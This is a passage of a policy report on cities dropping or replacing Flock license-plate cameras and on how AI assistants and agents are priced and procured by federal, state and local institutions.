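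Flagstaff, Arizona, first tried to keep its 36 Flock cameras under tighter rules. Its police left the statewide and national networks, shared data with only two local agencies and cut storage from 30 days to 14. The council ended the contract anyway, and the mayor said the community had lost trust in Flock. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told customers that activists were mounting a "coordinated attack" on them. The police chief of Staunton, Virginia, objected that residents asking questions were "democracy in action", and the city announced a few days later that it was ending its contract.

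Many of the early departures were in liberal college towns, where immigration enforcement was the main worry. Reports of officers tracking former partners gave people elsewhere a reason to object that was unrelated to immigration. As early as October 2022, police in Kansas arrested a lieutenant from Kechi, which borders Bel Aire, for using Wichita's plate readers to stalk his wife. By August 2026, the Washington Post had found more than 50 officers facing accusations, charges or convictions for misusing plate readers, according to Fortune (2026). An outside tip, rather than Flock's audit tool, exposed a sheriff's investigator in Albany, New York, who had searched for an ex-girlfriend's plate almost 3,000 times.

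Misread plates added to the anger because they led police to stop innocent drivers, sometimes at gunpoint. Police in Roseville, California, found that 71% of the 1,427 alerts they analyzed from 2023 and 2024 were misreads. Flock said Roseville had an unusual camera arrangement and older equipment. An inspector general in Los Angeles alleged that police there had investigated 161 car owners in two months after Flock wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

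Even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts, because stolen cars are rare. Suppose 200 of a million passing cars are stolen, and the software flags all 200 but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other cars. It will send about 500 false alerts and 200 true ones, so about 71% of its alerts will be wrong. Officers therefore have to check the plate themselves before stopping anyone.

Publicity also played a part. A Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 showed how Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, could use its customers' cameras to find lost dogs. The advertisement wasn't about Flock, but Ring canceled a planned link with Flock after viewers objected, and several cities then dropped Flock too (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*).

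### How many places left?

The most widely quoted count of departures, from the Oakland campaign group Secure Justice, is 214 cities and counties between 2021 and late August 2026. TechSpot (2026) reports that 165 of these departures came in 2026, including 90 in August, about four times as many as in July.

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* draws on a spreadsheet that volunteers help maintain. It includes suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations, and it dates each one by the vote, announcement or news report, not by when the cameras were turned off. Its figures are higher than those in EFF's review of 2025, Common Dreams, ACLU of San Diego (2026) and OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026), partly because the sources cover different periods and kinds of decision.

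| Reported by | Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | From February 2025 to the end of the year | At least 23 | Programs ended, canceled or rejected |
| Common Dreams | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | Terminated contracts |
| ACLU of San Diego | To July 2026 | More than 55 | Ended contracts |
| OPB | To August 2026 | At least 100 | Cameras deactivated or contracts canceled, including similar companies' |
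| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals |

These lists can include places where the cameras stayed on. EFF counted Denver among its 2025 successes, but the city's Flock cameras ran until the end of March 2026.

Even the highest count is only about 3.6% of the more than 6,000 communities that Flock says it serves, although the share of public customers who left would be higher because Flock's total includes private neighborhoods. The pace in August was much more serious for the company. The 90 departures that month were about 1.5% of 6,000, while Tyler loses about 2% of its customers in a year.

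Flock said in August that new city partnerships had outpaced non-renewals by about ten to one that year. It didn't publish the number of new customers, so outsiders can't check the ratio. If all 165 departures counted as non-renewals, Flock would have needed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, far more than its earlier pace of nearly 1,000 communities a year. Flock may have excluded contracts that cities suspended or ended early. The ratio also counts a village with three cameras the same as Los Angeles.

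By December, Flock was calling the past year its most challenging. It cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs on December 2 after growing more slowly than expected, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the company had employed around 1,600 people before a round of voluntary departures in October. It therefore lost more than a third of its staff in about two months. Investors had valued it at $8.4 billion in April.

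The layoffs suggest the backlash hurt Flock, but they don't show that its camera network was shrinking. A company that hires for rapid growth may have to cut jobs when growth merely slows. Flock called some of its problems industry-wide and didn't blame cancellations specifically. In *An Important Update on Our Team*, Flock Safety said it would refocus on drones, "responsible" plate readers and community safety.

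### What did the cities reverse?

A city that stops using Flock may give up license plate readers or just switch suppliers. The table sorts 17 places whose decisions in 2025 and 2026 are clear from news reports, public records or the case list of the Institute for Justice (2026).

| Outcome | Places |
|---|---|
| Ended Flock (10) | Sedona, Flagstaff and Tempe, Arizona; Santa Cruz and Mountain View, California; Arvada, Colorado; Hillsborough, North Carolina; Staunton, Virginia; El Lago, Texas; Maries County, Missouri |
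| Changed vendor (4) | Denver and Longmont, Colorado; Kenosha, Wisconsin; Reno, Nevada |
| Renewed with conditions (3) | Dunwoody, Georgia; Cleveland, Ohio; Oklahoma City, Oklahoma |

This is a convenience sample drawn largely from news coverage, so its proportions are not reliable estimates for the country. A random sample from the institute's list, which gives a date, outcome and reason for each place, would be better for studying departures. Researchers would need council minutes to find unpublicized renewals.

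At least four of the ten places that stopped using Flock turned against plate readers in general, not only Flock's. Tempe shut off all 33 of its cameras in August 2026 and said it would not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). The city had found no misuse of its own system, but the mayor said "the risk of misuse is too great" (The Signal, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*). Sedona ended its camera program permanently, Arvada's police chief said the city would stop using plate readers, and El Lago began drafting a ban. Maries County, by contrast, canceled after Flock's representatives failed to turn up for a meeting.

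Reno kept its plate readers but changed vendors. In October 2026 the council voted 5-2 for an eight-year, $21.8 million agreement with Axon that includes replacements for the Flock cameras, according to *Flock is out in Reno* (Heath, 2026). That averages about $2.7 million a year, enough to rent roughly 900 Flock cameras at $3,000 each, so most of the money presumably pays for other Axon products. Kenosha is replacing 31 Flock cameras with 31 from Axon, which already supplied its body cameras, Tasers and evidence storage. A deputy chief told a city committee that the long contract would save money, according to FOX6 News' *Flock out, Axon in*.

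Changing vendors takes a city's new records out of Flock's network, which matters if residents mainly feared nationwide search. But the new cameras still record everyone who passes, and another company can also offer sharing. The change may also make opposition harder. Axon's cameras can attach to existing streetlights and blend in, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*. Flock's rivals have drawn almost no large protests, and an EFF analyst quoted in WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* thinks this is partly because Flock's cameras are so easy to recognize.

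Renewal with conditions can bring more local control than the original approval did, although none of the conditions described here apply to the rest of the network. Oklahoma City's 5-3 vote in August 2026 was its third renewal since 2023, but the first to add detailed limits on how police could use the data, the Oklahoma City Free Press reports. Cleveland's council approved its extension in July, according to *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal* (Oprea, 2026). *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Mayors Innovation Project, 2026) reports that Dunwoody's mayor advises other cities to begin with a needs assessment that involves both police and civilian leaders.

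### Why a subscription is easier to leave

Subscription pricing helped plate readers spread, but it also made them easier to remove. At Flock's list price of $2,500 per camera per year, Tempe's 33 cameras would cost $82,500 a year, which the city would save by leaving when the contract ends. If the city had bought 33 cameras at $15,000 each, it would have spent $495,000 up front, and switching them off would save only the upkeep, or $33,000 a year at $1,000 per camera. A council with doubts about its cameras therefore has a stronger financial reason to remove them if they are rented.

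Renewal dates also help. Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in the summer of 2026. Opponents may need several attempts, as in Oklahoma City. Police may also keep using the cameras after a contract expires, as Cleveland's did when theirs ran out in June and the council was considering an extension.

Because Flock owns the equipment, a city may also have to wait for the company to remove it. 404 Media reports that Dayton, Ohio, and Evanston, Illinois, covered their cameras with trash bags while they waited. Flock says it can deactivate cameras remotely, but residents can't tell by looking at a camera whether it is off.

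Some local governments got out of their contracts because the original purchase had broken their rules. Officials in Knox County, Tennessee, had bought Flock cameras in batches of $24,990, just under the $25,000 threshold at which the mayor's office normally reviews purchases. The county later asked for the cameras' removal, and the contract was declared invalid. Flock replied that governments should follow their own purchasing rules. One county is too little evidence to tell how common such purchases are, but the claim about cost thresholds predicts them.

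Long bundles weaken the advantages of renting. If Reno's agreement runs its full term, the city may not have to vote on its plate readers again until 2034. A future council could stop the funding, but it might have to renegotiate the rest of the package. A vendor can also wait out a dispute by providing its service for free, as Flock did in Denver. Or a rival could offer a free first year, as Axon once did with body cameras, which would make it cheaper to switch vendors than to do without the technology.

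The pooled data give police another reason to stay. In the thousand-town example, cameras whose local benefit fell short of their fee became worthwhile once about two-thirds of the towns had joined. If a third of the towns left, the shared data would no longer make up the difference for the others, who would then have reason to leave too. The departures up to August 2026 were nowhere near a third of Flock's customers. Departures could spread sooner within one region, since police depend mainly on nearby cameras, and Denver, Longmont and Arvada are all in the same part of Colorado. But when Denver left, Flock said it still served more than a hundred cities in the state, according to Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026).

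Many councils still chose to keep their contracts. Carrollton, Texas, renewed its contract for 82 cameras in September 2026 despite residents' objections to the surveillance and the cost (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*). Some of these councils may have considered the abuses and concluded that the cameras' help in solving crimes outweighed them.

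### Decisions by states, courts and Congress

Langley told critics to take their concerns to their city councils, according to OPB. But a council controls only its own cameras. Several higher authorities have tried to set wider rules, which vary greatly in how much they cover.

Florida went furthest among the states. On August 31, 2026, its transportation department barred plate readers of every brand from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had attacked the technology a few days earlier, and several sheriffs then gave up Flock on other roads too, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The ban was a collective decision, at least for state highways, made by a state agency under a governor who answers to every Florida voter. It took only days once the governor wanted it, and a later administration could undo it as quickly because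 the legislature had not written it into law.

Texas took a narrower step on August 28, when Governor Greg Abbott stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Just afterward, the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had quietly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them. El Paso and several smaller places then ended their contracts, The Record reports. Some may have done so because they lost a subsidy, others because of the political mood. Texas cities could still keep their cameras, as Carrollton did when it renewed its contract two weeks later.

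Legislatures had started earlier, with mixed results. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 limits storage of plate-reader records to 21 days, restricts why police may search them, and largely prevents police from sharing them outside the state without a court order or similar legal demand. Unlike most earlier storage limits, it directly addresses the network through which departments share records. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have tightened the state's rules. By August 2026, thirteen states required audits of plate-reader use and eight made misuse a separate crime. Audits can deter individual misuse, such as stalking, but they don't settle whether thousands of departments should be able to search the same records.

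Courts could settle part of that question by requiring a warrant. The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but judges have long held that an officer may read a license plate on a public road. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone-location records, because those records reveal so much about the person's life. The dispute over plate readers is whether enough separate sightings of a car reveal as much, and so should also require a warrant.

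The main court test has been in Norfolk, Virginia. In June 2024, a state judge compared the city's 172 Flock cameras to a tracking device and excluded evidence that police had gathered without a warrant. A state appeals court reversed that ruling in 2025. The Institute for Justice had meanwhile sued the city on behalf of two local drivers. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city because its cameras didn't capture enough to track all of a person's movements. The drivers appealed. The Supreme Court has not ruled on license plate readers.

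The federal judge's reasoning allows a different answer as networks grow. If the test is how much of a person's movements the police can reconstruct, 172 cameras in one city might pass while a search of 120,000 cameras fails. A warrant rule for such searches would bind every department, whatever its contract allowed, and towns could keep their cameras. However, a court can rule only when someone brings a suitable case, which usually happens after the technology has spread.

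Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act in October 2026. The bill would prohibit federal agencies from using plate readers, cut off federal funding for state and local use of them, and let people sue over federal violations of their rights. It would not ban the company or its products, and towns could keep any cameras they paid for themselves and search one another's records. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will expire in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it. The concern is not confined to one party, since Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, is also investigating Flock's handling of data.

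### The precedent of red-light cameras

Red-light cameras show how far the use of a technology can decline after it has spread. They photograph cars that enter an intersection after the signal turns red, and the owner gets a ticket by mail. Vendors often installed the cameras at their own expense in return for a monthly fee or a share of the fines, so a city could start using them without a capital budget.

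The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by car insurers, has tracked the number of American communities with programs.

| Year | Communities with red-light cameras, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 25 |
| 2010 | 500 |
| 2012 | 540 |
| 2015 | 470 |
| 2018 | 420 |
| Early 2020s | 340 |

The total fell by more than a third from its peak, although a low initial cost had helped the cameras spread. Voters in some cities rejected them, courts struck down some local programs, and a bribery scandal in Chicago damaged the industry's reputation. Texas banned the cameras in 2019.

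Plate readers may be harder to remove than red-light cameras. Red-light cameras lead to fines, so the drivers they affect know about them and can complain to the city that runs them. Most drivers never learn who has searched for their plates. Red-light cameras also gain little from cameras in other cities, so a city can remove its own with almost no effect on the others and without losing access to shared data.

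The decline in red-light cameras was not necessarily an improvement. The insurance institute compared large cities that had switched theirs off with others that kept them, and estimated that switching them off raised the rate of fatal crashes caused by running red lights by 30%. The voters who removed the cameras may have accepted that risk or not known about it. Meanwhile, more communities adopted speed cameras, so opposition to red-light cameras didn't end automated ticketing.

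Long contracts also delayed the effect of collective decisions. Houston's voters rejected red-light cameras in November 2010, when the city's contract still had years to run. The cameras briefly came back on in 2011, and the city eventually agreed to pay the vendor about $4.8 million to settle the dispute. The Texas ban of 2019 let some cities keep their cameras until their contracts expired, so drivers there continued to get tickets after the ban.

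## How are AI agents being sold to institutions now?

The AI products that companies have sold to public institutions so far are mostly chat assistants. An assistant answers a question or drafts a letter, and an employee decides what to do with the result. An agent can take the next steps itself, such as opening a case, checking an applicant's records and updating the file, if the institution gives it access to those systems. Employees can discard a poor draft, but they may never notice when an agent updates a record incorrectly.

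A contract often doesn't show whether an institution is using chat products or agents. The discount in Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) applies to both the company's chat products and its API, which programmers use to build its Claude models into other software, including agents. An agency that signed up for chat could build an agent under the same agreement. Counts of customers and licenses therefore show how far AI products have spread, but not how many institutions let software act for them.

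### The dollar offers and what replaced them

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, announced that each agency could get ChatGPT for $1 under a program called OneGov (GSA, 2025). Within two months it had similar offers for Claude at $1, Google's Gemini at $0.47 and xAI's Grok at $0.42. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that 43 agencies had signed up by December. According to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products by May 2026, giving about 3.4 million people access.

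GSA's reason for the $1-or-less AI deals was that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. Axon made the same case for its free body cameras. But a company that sells below cost usually expects to earn the money back later. Ask Sage, which sells AI to federal agencies, protested that very low first-year prices without clear prices for later years could reduce competition, according to Centre Law Group's *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*.

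The first offers were due to end in September 2026. The table shows what followed.

| Product | Promotional price | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Half price for usage from October 2026 to the end of 2028, with no license fee or minimum |
| Claude | $1 per agency | 40% off usage, with no minimum, after a one-month extension |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | The same price, extended twice, until February 28, 2027 |
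| USAi, GSA's own AI platform | Free | A platform fee plus the cost of usage |

The ChatGPT terms come from GSA. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the Claude terms, and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) covers the Gemini extension. *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reports the new charge for GSA's platform. An official told Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*, that GSA handles acquisition and testing for the agencies in return for that charge.

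Gemini's price is still flat, but an agency can't tell from the new terms for ChatGPT, Claude and USAi what it will pay, because the bill now depends on how much its staff use the software. It can't tell from GSA's savings figures either. GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion for roughly 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. It presumably compared the promotional prices with normal ones. An agency that would have bought a few hundred licenses at full price, or none, did not save $400 on every employee who received one.

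The Department of Health and Human Services is the best-documented example of what can follow the end of a cheap offer. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to expire, it announced that it would award Anthropic an interim contract without competition, as Alder reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, because "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Those needs included chat, drafting and summarizing, which rival products also offer. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called this a questionable use of a sole-source award and an apparent admission that the department depended on Claude.

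The department may not be tightly locked in, because it plans to hold a competition and choose several suppliers, and a short contract keeps the service running until then. It had also shown that it could switch suppliers. Earlier in 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government. If Anthropic's rivals win the competition, that would show the lock-in was mild.

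Tillipman worries that users get used to a particular chat assistant, though she doesn't think these products create much technical lock-in. In a webinar that FedScoop reported, she said she would weep if she had to delete her own Claude account and the projects in it. An agency with thousands of such users would face complaints and retraining if it switched, even to an equally good product.

The federal offers spread AI quickly, but they are poor evidence that it spread without governance. One administration publicly said it wanted agencies to adopt AI and had GSA negotiate the prices. People can object to that policy, but accountable officials chose it for the whole federal government. Centralized buying also did not slow the spread, so low prices can spread AI quickly even without thousands of separate buyers.

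The replacements reach much further than the originals. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) extends its terms to every state, local and tribal government. Including federal employees, the eligible workforce is about 23 million people. A town can order directly, through a reseller or from a cloud marketplace. For local governments this works like cooperative purchasing, since GSA has already negotiated the price. GSA removed most of the work that might have made Bel Aire consider whether its clerks should use ChatGPT, though it did not make that decision for the city.

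### Microsoft's free security upgrades

An earlier federal giveaway has already ended. In 2021, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security after Russian hackers broke into several agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft offered $150 million in technical services and free upgrades. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated what happened next and interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

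Many federal employees were using a Microsoft license called the G3. Microsoft had tried for years to move agencies to the G5, which included better security tools and cost nearly 60% more at retail. Agencies resisted, partly because they already had similar tools from other companies. Under the offer, agencies could have the G5's security features free for up to a year, and Microsoft's consultants would install them and train staff.

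The consultants mattered as much as the price. Microsoft had recently offered agencies a free year of one security tool and was surprised by how few accepted. Installing new software is a lot of work even when the license is free. The consultants helped agencies get the upgrades running quickly, but agencies would have had to do similar work again to switch away from them.

Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to cancel competing products, which they called redundant. Suppose an agency pays $100 per employee for the cheaper license and $60 for other companies' security tools. Moving to a $160 license and canceling those tools costs nothing extra. But if Microsoft later raises its price, the agency must choose, buy and install replacements for everything it canceled before it can return to the $100 license.

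Former salespeople told ProPublica that all the Defense Department customers that accepted the offer, including every military branch, began paying for the G5 when their agreements came up for renewal in 2022 and 2023. Many civilian agencies did too. Executives at two competing security companies said they lost federal business as a result.

Lock-in is one possible cause of the 100% renewal rate among those customers, but there are others. Microsoft attributes the renewals to the products' performance and says that agencies were free to choose other vendors. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, said "we knew it worked". The attacks had also given agencies a new reason to pay for security. Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and the main named one, Karan Sondhi, now works for one of the competitors that lost business. There is stronger evidence of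 what Microsoft planned. Three people who worked in sales said that a vice president had asked for forecasts of which Defense Department customers would become paying users when the free period ended.

Purchasing rules had little effect on the offer. Agencies signed agreements to accept the consultants' work as a gift, which federal law allows if the donor agrees in writing not to be paid. Microsoft treated the free software as a 100% discount on contracts that agencies already held, so they did not need to hold a new competition. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought giving away the software might have broken the rule against gratuities from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way.

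ProPublica later compared the Microsoft offer with the $1 AI deals. The comparison is closest for AI that an agency has connected to its own records and permissions, because changing vendors would mean rebuilding those connections. A chat assistant that staff open in a browser is much easier to replace. Microsoft's free offer had also moved many agencies onto the G5 license. Under a OneGov agreement of September 2025, agencies that already had the G5 could get Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, free for up to a year.

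### Offices, permits, classrooms and clinics

Outside the federal offers, AI reaches institutions through several kinds of sale.

| Buyer | Product | Price | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada's unemployment agency, 2024 | A Google system for benefit appeals | About $1.4 million | Drafts a ruling for a human referee |
| City and county of Los Angeles, 2025 | Archistar's plan checker | Free to both governments | Checks building designs against local codes |
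| California State University, 2025 | ChatGPT Edu | $16.9 million for 18 months | Chat assistant |
| New Hampshire, 2024 | Khan Academy's Khanmigo | $2.3 million | Tutors students and helps teachers prepare |
| Medicare in six states, 2026 | Review of requests for certain treatments | A share of the spending avoided | Recommends whether Medicare should pay |

None of these is clearly an agent as this report uses the term. Each produces an answer, a draft or a recommendation, as Axon's Draft One does for police reports.

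Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month, on top of the license for Word, Outlook and its other programs. At that price, a city with 200 office workers would pay $72,000 a year, so someone has to decide that it is worth buying. In January 2025, Google instead added Gemini to its standard business plans and raised their price by about $2 per user per month, so customers who renewed their email and documents got the AI as well. Both companies also sell tools for building agents, and Will reports that Google began previewing a set of agents for government services in October 2026.

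Specialist systems usually cost enough to attract attention. Nevada's contract went before the state's Board of Examiners, whose members include the governor. New Hampshire's went before its elected Executive Council, even though federal money paid for that contract. Those votes are evidence against the idea that AI is generally adopted without elected officials reviewing it. After the January 2025 fires, charities and companies paid for Los Angeles's plan checker, and the state negotiated a contract that other California governments could use.

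The products in this group that come closest to being agents answer telephone calls. Dispatch centers in places such as Snohomish County, Washington, have used an AI voice system from the company Aurelian for non-emergency calls. It asks the caller questions, files a report and transfers real emergencies to a person. In 2025, the city of Kyle, Texas, began using Salesforce's Agentforce on its line for residents' requests. Salesforce charged $2 per conversation when it introduced Agentforce.

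**Universities and schools.** California State University's agreement covered about 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. It cost roughly $32 per person over 18 months, or $1.80 a month, far less than an individual subscriber pays. The total was large enough to make news, but a single campus department could have bought a few dozen ordinary licenses without anyone outside it noticing.

Schoolteachers can often get AI tools without their employer buying anything. In November 2025 OpenAI made a version of ChatGPT free to American schoolteachers until June 2027. Google includes Gemini at no extra charge in the software that many schools already use. Teachers can use these tools unless their district forbids them or, in some cases, switches them off.

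Even an expensive, well-publicized purchase can fail quickly. Los Angeles Unified School District agreed to pay up to $6 million for a chatbot called Ed, which it launched in March 2024. The company behind it collapsed within about three months, after the district had paid roughly half the money.

**Hospitals.** AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Advertised prices run from about $100 to several hundred dollars per clinician per month. Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit health system, made one company's scribe available across 40 hospitals in 2024. State or local governments own only about a fifth of American community hospitals, so in most hospitals managers make the decision and have no council vote to avoid.

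AI scribes have better evidence behind them than most AI that institutions buy. One of Kaiser's medical groups estimated that scribes saved its doctors 15,791 hours over about 2.5 million visits, which is only about 23 seconds per visit. A randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, assigned 238 doctors to use one of two scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group, and the other had no clear effect. A hospital that relied on evidence about scribes in general could easily have bought the one with no clear effect.

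### Paying by the seat, by use or by result

The Flock contracts in earlier sections charged a fixed price per camera, so a council could calculate the total cost from the number of cameras. AI companies have been moving away from that pricing model.

Under per-seat pricing, the vendor charges for each person with access. OpenAI's normal government fee is $15 per user per month, so a city would pay $36,000 a year for 200 employees, and a department would pay $1,800 for ten. In most places, the department could put that $1,800 on a purchasing card. If twenty departments each bought ten seats, the city would spend the same $36,000, but no single purchase would be large enough for anyone to review.

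With a per-use price, the customer pays for the text that the model reads and writes, measured in units called tokens. Agents use far more tokens than chat does because they may read hundreds of pages and try a task several times. A few heavy users can therefore account for most of the bill, as an analyst quoted by Wilkinson warned.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a city gives all 200 employees free access to an AI service. Of these, 180 ask occasional questions and use $5 worth a month each. The other 20 run agents and use $300 worth each. The monthly bill is $900 for the first group and $6,000 for the second, so 10% of the users account for 87% of the cost. If the city requires a council vote for spending above $50,000, total spending passes that limit in the eighth month.

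Whether the council then gets a say depends on the purchase order. With no minimum and no license fee, staff can reasonably estimate the purchase at a few thousand dollars, which needs no vote. But public purchase orders usually carry a ceiling, and OpenAI offers spending controls. If the ceiling is $50,000, the city has to raise it in the eighth month or stop the service, and the council gets a say. This is better in one respect than a flat subscription, because growing use brings the purchase back for review. By then, however, 20 employees have built their work around the agents, and the council is hearing about them for the first time.

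Under per-result pricing, the buyer pays for each finished task. If Kyle's residents held 40,000 conversations a year with an agent at $2 each, the city would pay $80,000. That is easy to compare with the cost of staff, provided the city and the vendor agree on what counts as a result, including whether to count a conversation that ends because the resident gives up in frustration.

Since January 2026, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, has paid companies to review requests for certain treatments in six states, using AI among other methods. Their pay depends on how much spending they avert. The government pays nothing up front, so budget limits don't prevent it from hiring them. But a company earns more when Medicare pays for less treatment, which gives it a reason to recommend refusals. Red-light camera companies that took a share of the fines had a similar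 incentive. Medicare requires a clinician to make any denial and adjusts the companies' payments for quality.

### Who is using it?

Vendors' figures can blur the difference between access and use. OpenAI announced in September that more than a million government employees "have access to ChatGPT", which is a count of accounts on offer. But a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over a million government users, which implies that people use those accounts.

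Anthropic reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies used Claude in October 2026. Even if all of them were local governments, they would be about 0.5% of the 91,438 in the country. The company also reports that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year, but it gives no starting figure. Many local governments probably use other companies' products, but there is no evidence here that Claude has spread among them the way Flock spread among police departments.

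Federal inventories also show fast growth from a low base. Agencies reported more than twice as much AI use in 2024 as in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. An entry can be anything from a translation tool to a system that helps decide benefits, so the total isn't a count of agents either.

Surveys of other institutions are older and ask different questions.

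| Who answered | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2,232 public school teachers, for Gallup | 2024–25 school year | 60% had used an AI tool for work, and 32% did so at least weekly |
| Non-federal acute care hospitals, in a national survey | 2024 | 71% used predictive AI connected to their patient records |
| Government professionals, for Thomson Reuters | Mid-2026 | 27% had used AI tools that their employer had not approved |

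The hospital figure is the easiest to misread because it covers predictive AI, which estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. Hospitals used predictive AI years before chatbots, and most got it from the company that supplies their records system. None of the three questions was about agents, and models have improved so much since 2024 that the first two answers are probably out of date.

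FedScoop reported the 27% figure from Thomson Reuters without saying how many people were surveyed or where they worked. The figure could be too low, since people may hesitate to admit breaking a rule. Unapproved use is the clearest case of an institution adopting AI without deciding to, because an employee can use a free account without a purchase, contract or budget. Clearview AI reached police departments in much the same way. But the officers' searches drew on a shared database of faces, while a clerk who pastes a resident's letter into a chatbot mainly puts that resident's information at risk.

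Banning these tools may make unapproved use worse if the employer offers no alternative. That was a sensible argument for the $1 offers. The same risk also makes the offers harder to end, because staff may turn to personal accounts if their agency withdraws an approved assistant.

Some institutions have the opposite problem and pay for licenses that staff rarely use. Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 employees from October to December 2024. They used it an average of 1.14 times per working day, and the department found no robust evidence that it had made them more productive. A larger British trial in the same months, with 20,000 civil servants, reported savings of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates. In the Los Angeles hospital trial, doctors with an AI scribe used it in only about a third of their visits.

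Low use weakens the case that a cheap offer makes an agency dependent, because an agency can easily drop an assistant that most of its staff seldom open. Per-use pricing makes unused licenses nearly free, so an agency has less reason to remove access.

### Which purchases do the rules cover?

The main federal rule is a White House budget office memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It directs agencies to bring together experts in areas such as privacy, security and law when they buy AI, and to watch for dependence on one vendor. Contracts must permanently bar the vendor from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's nonpublic data without the agency's consent. Agencies must also try to identify in advance any "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect someone's benefits, housing or civil rights.

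The memo has no exemption for low prices, so it covers $1 contracts. But it took effect for solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025, after GSA had announced the first $1 offers. It also applies when an agency uses an option to renew an older contract, so it should eventually cover many of the early purchases.

The memo's largest gap is for software that agencies already have. It exempts widely sold commercial products that have AI built into them, such as word processors. To decide whether a product qualifies, an agency asks whether it is widely available for the public to buy and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. The exemption made sense when embedded AI meant small conveniences such as a spelling checker, which clearly qualifies. But it might now also cover an office suite with an agent that can read an employee's email and act on it, because people still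 buy the suite mainly to write and send messages.

In December 2025, OMB added to these rules with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality. Under the memo, agencies should amend older contracts before using an option to extend them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB renews it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and puts too little scrutiny on existing contracts. The memo's requirements also cover what a model writes and don't address what an agent may do.

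GSA proposed a standard contract clause for AI in March 2026. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agreed that the government needed better terms but thought the draft went too far. GSA has since added its own AI terms to the OpenAI agreement. Central buying means a single negotiation can protect every agency that orders, but it also concentrates risk. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, points out that one breach at a major supplier could expose data from much of the government.

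Federal memos do not bind towns. The nearest local equivalents come from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that San José started in 2023. It publishes a model vendor agreement and a fact sheet for companies to describe how their AI works and how well it performs. These give a small city terms it could not have written alone. But they bind a company only if it signs them, and a city that accepts a vendor's standard terms online has no chance to ask the vendor to sign.

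City reviews can catch those purchases. Tempe's review, described earlier, covers every AI acquisition, and Seattle's 2023 policy on generative AI applies to software even if it is free or part of a pilot. Both require an employee to notice that a product needs review, which is less likely when the AI arrives in a software update.

| Rule | Free or very cheap tools | AI added to existing software |
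|---|---|---|
| Federal memo of April 2025 | Covered if there is a contract | Exempt in common commercial products, otherwise covered at renewal |
| Federal memo of December 2025 | Covered if there is a contract for a language model | Older contracts change before they are extended |
| GovAI Coalition terms | Only if the vendor signs them | Only if the vendor signs them |
| Tempe and Seattle reviews | Covered | Covered if staff notice and submit it |
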